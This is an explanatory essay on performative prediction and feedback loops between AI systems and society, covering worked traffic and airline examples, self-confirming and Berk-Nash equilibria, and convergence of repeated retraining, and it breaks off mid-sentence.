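# Feedback loops between AI systems and society, and agents that do not model their own influence

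## What does it mean for an AI system to change the world it reasons about?

An AI system that forecasts traffic, scores loan applicants or answers questions also affects the people it deals with: drivers change their routes, applicants rearrange their finances, and readers change their minds. These effects show up in the data the system receives next, so it reasons about a world it has partly made. Economists and sociologists described this feedback loop decades before anyone built such systems, and machine learning researchers have studied it since 2020 under the name performative prediction. A system that ignores its own influence makes avoidable errors, but modelling that influence lets it push people towards outcomes that suit its objective.

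### Two roads and 1,000 drivers

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city every morning and can choose between two identical roads. Each road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. All the drivers use the same navigation service and follow its advice. The service recommends the road that was faster the day before.

On Monday the service recommends the north road. All 1,000 cars go there and the trip takes 10 + 1,000/50 = 30 minutes, while the empty south road would take 10 minutes. On Tuesday the service therefore recommends the south road, everyone switches, and the trip again takes 30 minutes. On Wednesday they are all back on the north road, and the cycle continues for as long as the service runs. If half the drivers took each road, every trip would take 10 + 500/50 = 20 minutes.

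The service's records are accurate, and more of them would not help, because each further day repeats the pattern. The forecast is wrong because it assumes yesterday's travel time on an empty road will hold today, when drivers will fill that road in response to the forecast.

An *agent* is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, and its *environment* is whatever those actions affect and those observations come from. In the two-road example, the agent is the service and the environment is the roads and the drivers. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed, in this case "recommend whichever road was faster yesterday". A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which a system's outputs change the world and the changed world becomes the system's later input. A *performative prediction* is a prediction that changes the outcome it is about. In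 *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) trace the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that does something by being said, such as "I promise". One of their examples is similar to the two roads. A crowd leaves a concert, an accident half-blocks the main road, and a small country road jams because it looks fastest on every phone.

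A forecast of 10 minutes that produces a trip of 30 is *self-defeating*. A *self-fulfilling* prediction moves the outcome closer to what was predicted. The standard example, from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), is a bank whose model estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Some forecasts come true without pushing anyone either way. If the navigation service announced 20 minutes on both roads, and drivers who saw no difference split evenly, the announcement would be right. A prediction that comes true after people have reacted to it is a *fixed point*.

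Self-defeating predictions are easier to detect from a system's records than self-fulfilling ones. The navigation service's forecasts are wrong by 20 minutes every day, which anyone who compares them with actual trips will notice. The bank's model appears accurate because the applicant it rated as risky did default. The bank has no record of whether the same person would have defaulted at a lower interest rate, so its accuracy figures cannot distinguish a sound forecast from one that caused the default.

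A self-defeating prediction is not always a failure, either. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then spend extra resources on them, an example Kehrenberg and colleagues take from Kim and Perdomo. The districts hope their predictions turn out wrong, and if the extra resources help these students graduate, the model will look inaccurate.

### Three kinds of unawareness

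An *unaware agent* is one whose model of the world lacks some or all of the links from its own outputs to what happens next. The links can be missing in different ways, and the difference matters for repairing the agent.

The navigation service does not represent its own influence, because its model contains two travel times but no variable for its advice. If the model included that variable, the service could calculate that trips take 30 minutes when it sends everyone one way and 20 minutes when it sends half each way, and it would split the traffic.

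Other agents model their own influence but assume that everyone else will keep doing the same thing. Suppose two rival navigation services each have 500 drivers and give all of them the same advice. Yesterday both chose the north road. Today each service counts its own cars correctly but assumes that its rival's 500 will stay on the north road. It therefore predicts that the trip will take 10 + 500/50 = 20 minutes on the south road, compared with 30 on the north road. Both services switch, so all 1,000 cars take the south road and the trip takes 30 minutes again.

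People adapt too, though less abruptly than rival software. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) sorts responses to a deployed system into behavioural, institutional and algorithmic ones. Students may change how they study when they have an AI tutor, so the tutor is then used by a different kind of learner. Pilots who rely heavily on autopilot can lose flying skill, which leaves the automation in the hands of less skilled pilots than its designers planned for. Organisations also restructure, and other AI systems retrain. The paper concedes that nobody may know how each response will unfold, but argues that designers can know in advance that there will be responses and that many will be strategic, so assuming no response is a poor default.

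An agent can also model roads and rivals well but be wrong about whether its actions are real or whom they reach. Suppose a service is configured for an audience of 50 drivers but has 1,000. It sees that the south road was empty yesterday, adds one minute for the 50 cars it expects to send there, and forecasts 11 minutes. With 1,000 cars, the trip takes 30. A service configured as if it were in a simulation, when its advice is really going out to phones, would add nothing for its own effect and forecast 10 minutes.

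Each of these cases produces the same 30-minute jam, but each needs a different fix. A service whose model has no term for its own advice needs one. A service that treats its rival as fixed needs a model of how the rival learns. A service that is wrong about how many drivers it advises needs the correct number, which it could get from its operators or work out from how many cars move when its advice changes, but not from better traffic modelling alone.

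AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that if a system is judged by the consequences of its actions, alignment requires anticipating how each action changes the system's surroundings, as well as understanding the model and the intentions behind it. The paper regards this as hard because societies have tipping points and do not respond in proportion to what is done to them.

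### How long the loop takes to close

Some loops close within a single interaction. If the navigation service refreshes its forecasts every minute, the choices of the first hundred drivers change the travel times that the next hundred see, even though nobody retrains the model. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a similar loop on video platforms, where a recommendation model predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click and watch.

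Other loops arise through *retraining*, in which developers repeatedly fit a model to the data produced under its previous version and deploy it again. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), which reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions, names these loops by where the decision re-enters the data. In a sampling feedback loop, the decision changes who appears in the data. A lender that refuses most applicants from one district will get fewer applications from there the next year, and so will have fewer applicants from that district to learn from. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that in extreme cases a group can vanish from the training data altogether. In an outcome feedback loop, the decision changes what the person goes on to do, as the bank's interest rate does. In a third kind of loop, the decision changes the features, which are the recorded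 facts about a person that the model uses to make its prediction. One system can have several of these loops at once.

The slowest loops pass through institutions and culture. Years of heavy traffic on a recommended road may lead a council to widen it, shops to open along it and employers to change their starting times. The road then differs from the one in the old data, for reasons that don't appear in any traffic log. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that the laws and norms governing AI also change while people and AI systems adapt to each other. In *Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006), the philosopher Ian Hacking gives an older example that doesn't involve AI. School bureaucracies use criteria to decide which children need special services, and those criteria come to define who counts as autistic.

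*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these routes in one small model with three variables: human cognition, data quality and the capability of the AI model. These affect one another as people use the system and publish its output, and developers retrain the model on the result. When simulated people rely more on AI, the whole system can slide into a state with little diversity and worse performance than it could have had. The deliberately simple simulation shows that plausible links between the variables can cause such a slide, but it does not measure how strong those links are among real people.

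### From economic forecasts to machine learning

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a book on whether anyone could forecast the economy. According to *Fortune Tellers*, Walter Friedman's (2014) history of the first American forecasters, Morgenstern wrote it during a stay at Harvard and had two objections to the forecasting he saw there. The first was that the economy was too complex to show the regular patterns that the Harvard Economic Service looked for. The second, which would hold even in a simple economy, was that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes pursuing Professor Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other will guess, and thought that adding more people made the problem worse. He and the mathematician John von Neumann used the same example in *The Theory of Games and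 Economic Behavior* (1944).

The announcement of 20 minutes on both roads shows that this claim does not hold in general. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed formally in 1954 that there is always a public forecast that comes true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

The sociologist Robert Merton took up the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. Merton's definition is narrower than most later usage because it requires the belief to be false at the start and become true through the behaviour it causes. He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on astronomers' predictions. His main concern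 was racial discrimination. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers, and the exclusion left many of those workers with few jobs other than strikebreaking. As evidence that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton pointed to industries where Black strikebreakers had all but disappeared after unions admitted Black workers.

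Merton also explained that self-fulfilling beliefs last because the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right. He called the result a "reign of error". A bank whose model rates an applicant as risky can likewise cite the applicant's later default as proof that the model was right. Merton discussed self-defeating predictions, which he called "suicidal", only in a footnote.

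Later writers rediscovered the idea under other names. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, lists the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" as one of them. Machine learning developed without this idea. Its usual set-up, supervised learning, assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution D, which the model cannot alter. Each example drawn from D is a pair Z = (X, Y) of features and an outcome, and the task is to find the model parameters θ (the numbers that determine its predictions) with the lowest average error on D.

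Perdomo and colleagues, who first circulated their paper in 2020, replaced D with D(θ). The function D(·) is the *distribution map*, which gives the data that the world will produce once a given model is in use. The error that counts is now

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ measures how wrong the model is on one example and E takes the average. They call PR the performative risk. The parameters θ appear in it twice, once in the predictions and once in the data against which the predictions are judged. That is why ordinary training methods, which assume that only the predictions change, no longer guarantee the best model. For the two roads the map is short enough to write out, with the service's advice in the place of θ:

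| Advice | North road | South road |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone north | 30 min | 10 min |
| Everyone south | 10 min | 30 min |
| Half each way | 20 min | 20 min |

The service advises everyone to take the south road because it expects the trip to take 10 minutes on that road and 30 on the north road. The advice itself makes the south road take 30 minutes and the north road 10.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner see three differences between machine-learning prediction and the older economics. First, Morgenstern worried about one central forecast for a whole economy, whereas a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and these individual predictions influence people. Second, the features can shift as well as the outcomes. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a family buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict students' success.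 Third, the model may be too simple to predict perfectly even if nobody reacted to it. All this applies even when people aren't trying to game the model, as with the drivers on the two roads, who only want to get to work.

### What the definition leaves out

In its basic form, Perdomo and colleagues' distribution map has no memory, so the same model deployed at two different times must produce the same data. Real drivers who have sat in a 30-minute jam every morning for six months will not respond to the next recommendation as they did to the first. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner defend the simplification because it isolates the model's deployment from all other causes of changing data. Researchers have since built versions in which the environment carries a state from one deployment to the next, which partly addresses this limitation.

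A distribution map describes how often each combination of features and outcomes occurs, but it assumes that the possible outcomes and their meanings are fixed. This assumption is reasonable for loan defaults but less reasonable when the outcome is a kind of person.

Hacking spent much of his career on such cases. He used the term *looping effect* for cases where a classification changes the people classified, and the changed people then force a change in the classification. For example, around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality. Their first patients had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17, the larger number had entered the standard description of the disorder, and therapists were drawing out further personalities as part of the treatment. Hacking traces how the classification, the people, institutions such as clinics and talk shows,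 the supposed knowledge, and the experts who produced it all changed together. The loop need not be harmful. In *Kinds of People* (2007), a lecture to the British Academy, he suggests that the subject peoples of the Persian Empire refined the goods they brought the king as tribute each year, and so changed the empire's stereotype of them.

Looping can occur even when experts did not invent the condition. Hacking thinks it absurd to claim that there were no high-functioning autistic people in 1950, but he argues that nobody at that time understood themselves, or dealt with friends and employers, under that description. How much the condition itself changes is open to dispute, since one with a regular biological basis might stay much the same while its descriptions change.

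When a predictive model changes what it predicts, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. If a model's outputs led clinics to diagnose milder cases of autism, the label would come to cover different people, and the model's error rates before and after the change would not be comparable. Systems that write text require a broader definition. *Technohybridism* (2026) groups Hacking with the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who showed that financial models can shape the markets they describe. It argues that generative systems differ from both cases because they circulate new formulations instead of sorting things that already exist, and people may then adopt those formulations as standard wording.

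## Why does an agent that ignores its own influence choose badly?

An agent that ignores its own influence mistakes the effects of its actions for independent facts about the world. It then acts on that mistake, which changes the data again, often in the same direction.

### The spiral-down effect

Airlines sell similar seats at different prices. Cheap tickets fill seats that would otherwise fly empty, but some travellers who would have paid full fare buy them too. An airline therefore holds back some seats for full-fare customers, and the number it holds back is the *protection level*. To set this number, it forecasts full-fare demand from past full-fare sales.

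Suppose a flight has 100 seats. Forty business travellers would pay $400 but will buy a $100 ticket if they can get one, and 90 leisure travellers will pay at most $100. Discount seats sell first, and business travellers get them in proportion to their numbers, 40 in every 130. The airline reserves as many seats for full-fare passengers as it sold at full fare on the previous flight, starting with the correct figure of 40.

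On the first flight the airline offers the other 60 seats at a discount. Business travellers buy an average of 60 × 40/130 = 18.5 of them. The remaining 21.5 business travellers pay full fare, and 18.5 protected seats fly empty. The airline had forecast 40 full-fare sales. Because its model doesn't include the effect of discount seats on full-fare sales, the airline concludes that demand has fallen and protects only 21.5 seats next time. That puts more discount seats on sale, business travellers buy more of them, and full-fare sales fall again.

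| Flight | Seats protected | Discount seats | Full-fare sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 21.5 | $14,615 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 78.5 | 15.9 | $14,189 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 84.1 | 14.1 | $14,058 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 85.9 | 13.6 | $14,018 |
| Eventually | 13.3 | 86.7 | 13.3 | $14,000 |

The protection level P stops falling at 13.3, where P = 40 − (40/130)(100 − P). The airline then forecasts 13.3 full-fare sales, protects 13.3 seats and sells 13.3, so its forecast is a fixed point, even though 40 people on every flight would still pay $400.

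If the airline sold no discount tickets, it would fly with 60 empty seats and earn 40 × $400 = $16,000. Each discount ticket brings in $100, but 40 in 130 go to someone who would have paid $400, so the average discount ticket costs the airline $123 in lost full fares. The airline's model leaves out this cost. It predicts that without the discount, the flight would have 13.3 passengers and earn $5,333.

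*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses this kind of decline mathematically. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated a 100-seat flight on which a discount ticket costs 70% of the full fare. About 150 customers want to fly. A third will buy only discount tickets, a third prefer a discount but will pay full fare if they must, and a third will buy only full-fare tickets. The airline's manager wrongly assumes nobody would switch between fares.

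The best protection level for this flight is 95. A manager who relied on the wrong assumption and never looked at sales would choose 70. The simulated manager started at 100 and revised the level after each flight, using a standard formula and the latest full-fare sales. The level sank to the worst possible value, so learning from sales data left the airline worse off than choosing 70 would have.

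Better record-keeping does not prevent the spiral, because even a count of every customer who asks for a full-fare ticket, including those the airline turns away, depends on how many discount seats it offered. Kleywegt and colleagues draw their evidence from a stylised model rather than from airlines' accounts, though they say that some practitioners know about the effect.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

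*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) uses two stories to illustrate the difference between agents that discover their mistake and agents that never do. In the first, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras, and people start breeding cobras to collect it. Some of the snakes escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. The governor cannot explain the increase with his model, so he learns that the bounty was a mistake. In the second, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They never skip the ritual, so they never see the sun rise without it. The tribe imagines an influence it lacks. The airline makes the opposite mistake of overlooking an influence it has, but like the tribe, it never takes the action that would reveal the error.

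Game theory has a name for this situation. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define a *self-confirming equilibrium* by two conditions:

1. Each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about how the others play.
2. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens while everyone follows these strategies.

The second condition allows any beliefs about situations that never arise, whereas the more familiar *Nash equilibrium* requires those beliefs to be correct too.

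The airline meets both conditions when it protects 13.3 seats. If only 13.3 people wanted full-fare tickets, protecting 13.3 seats would be the best choice, and the forecast is correct for flights with 86.7 discount seats. The airline is wrong about flights with no discount seats, but it never runs one. Under this definition, an agent unaware of its influence can therefore keep making a poor choice permanently, provided that influence would show up only under actions the agent sees no reason to take. The definition describes only where the airline ends up. On the way down to 13.3, every forecast was too high, and the airline could have noticed that full-fare sales fell each time it offered more discount seats.

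Levine and Fudenberg also stated conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium must have the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to one of their theorems and proved a replacement that needs a stricter condition. The counterexample does not affect the definition of self-confirming equilibrium.

False beliefs about untried actions can also lead an agent to try something bad. *Self-confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) connects this to economist Robert Lucas's warning that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. In the paper's example, a peasant can eat his seed corn or plant it and harvest four units. A dictator has promised to take one unit in peacetime and all four in wartime, and the chance of war is 50%, so planting is worth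 the risk. An econometrician sees that high taxes bring in four units and low taxes one, and recommends high taxes all the time. Under that policy, the peasant eats the seed and revenue falls to zero.

The econometrician left out the effect of tax policy on planting, just as the airline left out the effect of discounts on full-fare sales. The dictator discovers the omission because revenue collapses. An agent that overrates an untried action will try it and get a worse result than it expected, but it may never try a good action that it underrates.

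Laboratory experiments give some idea of what such undiscovered errors cost. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Fudenberg and Levine compared the money that players knowingly gave up with the money they lost because they did not know how the other player would have answered a different offer. The proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the responders' knowing losses. But subjects usually play only about ten rounds, so they have little opportunity to test other offers.

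### Berk-Nash equilibrium

In a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent's beliefs fit everything it observes. Some models can't achieve this because no setting of their parameters matches the data. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes the beliefs and actions that an agent with such a model settles on.

Take a single agent that chooses action x with probability σ(x) and then observes an outcome Y. The true probabilities of the outcomes are Q(Y | x). The agent's model offers a set of candidate probabilities Qθ(Y | x), one for each value of a parameter θ, and the true probabilities may not be among them. The misfit of a candidate is

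K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) · E[ln(Q(Y | x) / Qθ(Y | x))],

where the sum runs over the agent's actions and E averages over the outcomes that each action really produces. K is zero when the candidate is exactly right about every action the agent takes, and it grows as the candidate's predictions get worse. The agent's behaviour σ is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if it meets two conditions:

1. Every action the agent takes is optimal given its belief about θ.
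2. That belief puts all its weight on the values of θ with the lowest K.

K weights each action by how often the agent takes it, so the agent's behaviour affects which wrong belief fits best. An action the agent never takes has zero weight, so its belief about that action has no effect on the fit.

The navigation service from the two-road example can end up in such an equilibrium. Suppose it sends all 1,000 drivers down one road each day, keeps complete records, and assumes that each road has a typical travel time plus random variation unrelated to its advice. If it recommends each road on half the days, each road takes 30 minutes on the days it is recommended and 10 on the others. The best-fitting belief is that both roads typically take 20 minutes. Given that belief, neither road is better, so recommending each half the time is optimal and both conditions hold. The service forecasts 20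 minutes every day, but its drivers always take 30. Trying both roads regularly does not reveal its influence, because it treats the variation in travel times as random.

An agent can also account for its influence but underestimate it. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller can charge a price of 2 or 10. On average, customers buy 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, for revenues of 68 and 20. The seller knows that a higher price reduces sales but considers only effects smaller than the real one. If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting demand curve predicts sales of 10 units at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so 10 looks better. If the seller always charges 10, the best-fitting curves make 2 look better. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 on 35 occasions out of 36 and 10 on the other.

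An agent that underestimates its influence can therefore keep switching forever instead of settling on one mistake. Halpern and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents that can abandon their causal model when the evidence contradicts it. Such agents may revise their beliefs over infinitely many rounds without reaching the truth or stable behaviour.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under some technical conditions, every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also prove that if agents learn by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it settles on one of these equilibria, but they do not show that it must settle down. Their agents assume that the world stays the same from one round to the next, which is false if other agents are learning at the same time.

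### More data and deliberate variation

More data of the same kind makes an unaware agent more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose an agent compares two wrong beliefs whose misfits K differ by d. After t observations, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the better-fitting belief by roughly e^(td). The agent soon becomes almost certain of that belief, however far the belief is from the truth. After 1,000 flights at a protection level of 13.3, the airline has 1,000 confirmations of its forecast. Police who patrol mainly where they have recorded crime before risk building a similarly one-sided record.

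The airline needs to vary what it does, which it could do by closing the discount on a few flights chosen at random. On those flights it would sell 40 full-fare tickets, compared with 13.3 on the others. The 86.7 discount seats on each of the other flights therefore displace 26.7 full-fare sales, or about 0.31 per seat. At $400 a ticket, that is a loss of $123 for each $100 discount sale. The choice of flights should be random because managers choosing for themselves would probably close the discount on flights they expected to be busy. They could not then tell whether full-fare sales rose because of the closure or because more people wanted to fly.

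Experiments do not help an agent whose model cannot represent what they reveal. Suppose the airline closes the discount on one flight in ten but still treats full-fare demand as a single number, which it estimates by averaging all its flights. Its forecast settles at 17.0, which is wrong on every flight, because it sells 14.5 full-fare tickets on an ordinary flight and 40 on a flight without discounts. Esponda and Pouzo make the general point that an agent with a misspecified model can keep its incorrect beliefs even if it keeps experimenting. The airline needs both the experiment and a model in which full-fare sales depend on the number of discount seats.

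An experiment can also test the wrong change. Fudenberg and Levine describe two countries that give foreign investors monopolies. Occasionally one country refuses to grant one, and the investor moves all its money to the other. An international agency studies these episodes and concludes that a country without monopolies gets no benefit from foreign investment, while a country with them gets a benefit of 3.3. But if both countries ended their monopolies together, the investor could not get better terms by moving, and each country would get 4. More trials in one country at a time would still support the wrong policy.

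The agent must also be willing to experiment, but its false belief gives it a reason not to. The airline at 13.3 expects to lose $8,667 on any flight without discounts, but it would gain $2,000. Fudenberg and Levine studied this reluctance by simulating an agent that chooses repeatedly between a familiar option worth 0 and an untried one that pays either +1 or −1. The untried option is better on average, but the agent starts by believing it is worse.

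The results depended on how much the agent valued future payoffs and how pessimistic it was about the new option. An agent that valued each period's payoff at half the previous period's never tried the new option. For an agent that valued it at 90%, the result varied. When the new option's true average value was 0.9 and the agent's first estimate was −0.2, it spent about 97% of its time on the better option, with earlier periods counting for more. When the true average was 0.5 and the first estimate was −0.5, it never tried the new option.

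Small experiments are easier when the results come back quickly. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that an untested belief would make a business keep a bad price for long, since the business can change the price slightly and watch its profits. A government that changes how much it redistributes income may wait years to see the effect on output, and many other things will have changed by then.

### When ignoring one's influence is harmless

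Ignoring its own influence harms an agent's decisions only when that influence would change which action is best. If no traveller switched between fares and all the discount customers booked first, full-fare demand would not depend on the airline's decisions, and the standard formula would be correct. If business travellers took only one discount seat in every 100, the protection level would settle at 39.4 instead of 40, and the forecast would be almost right.

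Even a large influence can be harmless. Suppose 160 leisure travellers want to fly instead of 90, so business travellers get one discount seat in five. The protection level then falls from 40 to 25, and the airline underestimates full-fare demand by 15 people. Yet each discount ticket brings in $100 and costs only $80 in lost full fares, so the airline should sell as many as it can without turning full-fare customers away. Protecting 25 seats does this and earns $17,500, more than any other level would, so the airline chooses the best policy despite its wrong estimate.

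With these fares, the airline loses money on the average discount ticket once business travellers take more than one discount seat in four. In the original case their share was 40 in 130, or 31%, which is why the spiral cost the airline money. Even a small influence matters when it acts close to such a threshold.

More generally, a wrong model can lead to the right choice if it correctly predicts the effect of small changes to what the agent already does. Esponda and Pouzo show this with a worker whose tax rate rises with income but who believes it is constant. If the worker estimates the rate from how tax changes with income, the estimate is right at the worker's own income, and the worker works the right amount. If the worker divides total tax by total income instead, the estimate is too low and the worker works too much.

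Whether an agent's mistake looks harmless also depends on which agent it is compared with. In another of their examples, a government believes that higher inflation reduces unemployment, when only inflation that the public did not expect does so. The government therefore ignores how its policy shapes the public's expectations. Esponda and Pouzo show that it ends up with the same policy as a government that knows the true relationship, so the mistake appears harmless. But the better-informed government also treats the public's expectations as fixed when it chooses. The public expects the inflation under both governments, so neither reduces unemployment. In the same equations, a government that could commit to a policy in advance, and took into account its effect on expectations, would aim for zero inflation and have no more unemployment than the other two.

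## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has shaped?

The airline refitted its forecast after every flight until it settled at 13.3 full-fare sales. Developers do much the same when they retrain a machine-learning model on data it has shaped. The successive models may settle, swing back and forth or drift further and further, depending mainly on how strongly the model influences its data. If they settle, the final model fits the data it produces, but another model might have made smaller errors or led to a better outcome.

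### Stable and optimal models

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error after deployment, counting the effect of each candidate model on the data. Perdomo and colleagues write the two conditions with the distribution map D(θ) and the error ℓ on a single example:

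- θ_PS is stable if it gives the lowest E[ℓ(Z; θ)] of any θ when Z always comes from D(θ_PS).
- θ_PO is optimal if it gives the lowest E[ℓ(Z; θ)] of any θ when Z comes from D(θ), which changes with θ.

They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same equations can describe a bank that divides loan applicants into two equal groups, risky and safe. If the bank predicted a 50% chance of default for everyone, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group would default. But the bank sets interest rates by its predictions, so moving a group's prediction away from 50% moves its default rate in the same direction by a fifth as much.

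The bank first predicts a 70% default rate for the risky group, and 74% default. It retrains and predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the predictions approach 75%, which is stable because 75% of the group then defaults. For the safe group, the stable prediction is 25%.

The optimal model predicts default rates of 83.3% for the risky group and 16.7% for the safe group, but the actual rates are 76.7% and 23.3%. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 compared with 0.188. This is because its more extreme predictions push both default rates further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. This steering harms risky applicants, who default more often than they would under the stable model.

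Developers can check whether a model is stable by collecting data under it, retraining, and seeing whether the new model does better. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that no such check exists for whether a model is optimal, because that depends on how every other model would perform on data nobody has seen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since nothing in the data contradicts them.

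Both definitions concern only prediction error. Ignoring random variation, the airline's forecast of 13.3 is both stable and optimal because it is exactly right, but the airline still earns $2,000 less per flight than it could.

### When retraining settles down

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues relies on three quantities:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by a distance of 1, the data move by at most ε, where the movement is the smallest average distance that examples must travel to turn one data set into the other.
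- β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when an example moves. If an example moves by 1, the slope changes by at most β.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope steepens as the parameters move away from the best fit.

Retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if ε < γ/β, that is, if the data's sensitivity to the model is small enough relative to the curvature of the loss.

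The loss is like a bowl with the best-fitting model at the bottom. Changing the deployed model's parameters by 1 shifts the data by at most ε, which tilts the bowl by at most εβ. If the bowl has curvature γ, that tilt moves the bottom, and therefore the next model's parameters, by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, each change is smaller than the one before and the models converge. In the bank example the factor is 0.2, so the prediction's distance from 75% shrinks from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

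Retraining can fail to settle if any of the conditions is missing. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 0.5, and 1 whenever it is lower. No stable prediction exists, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The curvature of the loss matters even when the model's influence is tiny. If the loss is a nearly flat line rather than a curve, a very small change in the data can reverse its slope and move the best model from one end of its range to the other, and the next deployment can move it back.

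Perdomo and colleagues also show that every stable model lies close to every optimal one when influence is weak:

distance between θ_PO and θ_PS ≤ 2Lε/γ,

where L is the most that the loss on an example can change when the example moves by 1. Suppose the two models are a distance r apart. Switching from the stable model to the optimal one changes the data, which can reduce the error by at most Lεr. But the optimal model fits the stable model's data worse, and this costs at least γr²/2. The switch can only pay if Lεr is at least γr²/2, which gives the bound.

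Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated lender, using the records of 18,357 people from a public credit data set. The simulated applicants could alter three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. The model settled within a few rounds of retraining when features were hard to alter, but failed to settle when they were easy to alter. The researchers also tried adjusting the model by one small step per round instead of refitting it fully. None of their settings met the condition under which their theory guarantees that this method will settle, yet it still settled when applicants responded weakly. The researchers chose the applicants' response rule themselves, so the simulation cannot show how strongly real applicants respond.

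Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits neural networks because networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest data reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems.

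### Worlds that respond slowly or remember earlier models

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extended the distribution map so that each round's data depend on the previous round's data as well as on the current model. They found that retraining can fail to converge with this added dependence even when it would converge without it.

Suppose the outcome is 1 + 0.6 × the prediction, and each retrained model predicts the latest outcome. The predictions are 1, 1.6, 1.96 and so on, approaching 2.5. Now suppose the system also has memory, so that the outcome is 1 + 0.6 × the previous outcome + 0.6 × the prediction. Because the prediction equals the previous outcome, each new prediction is 1 + 1.2 × the last one. The predictions are then 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on, and they keep growing.

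The first-round response is the same in both cases, 0.6 points for each point added to the prediction. With memory, each response also feeds into the next. If the model then stayed the same, the total response would eventually reach 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5 points. Developers who measured only the first response would conclude that retraining was safe. Waiting for people to settle before retraining would not help here either, because the full response of 1.5 points is larger than the original one-point change.

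Brown and colleagues replace the condition ε < γ/β with the stricter ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now limits sensitivity to the previous data as well as to the model. In this example, ε must be below 0.5 instead of below 1. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models also grows to 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)).

Brown and colleagues also consider groups that respond in the same way but learn about each new model at different times. This delay alone does not stop retraining from converging under the original condition, whether developers retrain every round or wait for every group to catch up. In a simulation with three groups of loan applicants, waiting required fewer retrainings but more time overall. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group's head start gave it 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest group when the lender retrained every round, and 2.09% more when the lender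 waited.

These results depend on people responding by a fixed rule. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that such a rule exists, let alone determine how sensitive it is, so they advise reading their guarantees as conditional statements.

### When the model's influence is strong

The convergence theorem offers no guarantee for a video platform whose recommendations affect viewing more than the videos' quality does. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies such cases by assuming that part of the outcome, the stable signal, does not depend on the model. For a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video, the stable signal might be the video's quality, and the feedback is the extra viewing that a prominent position brings.

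In its simplest form, the model assumes that

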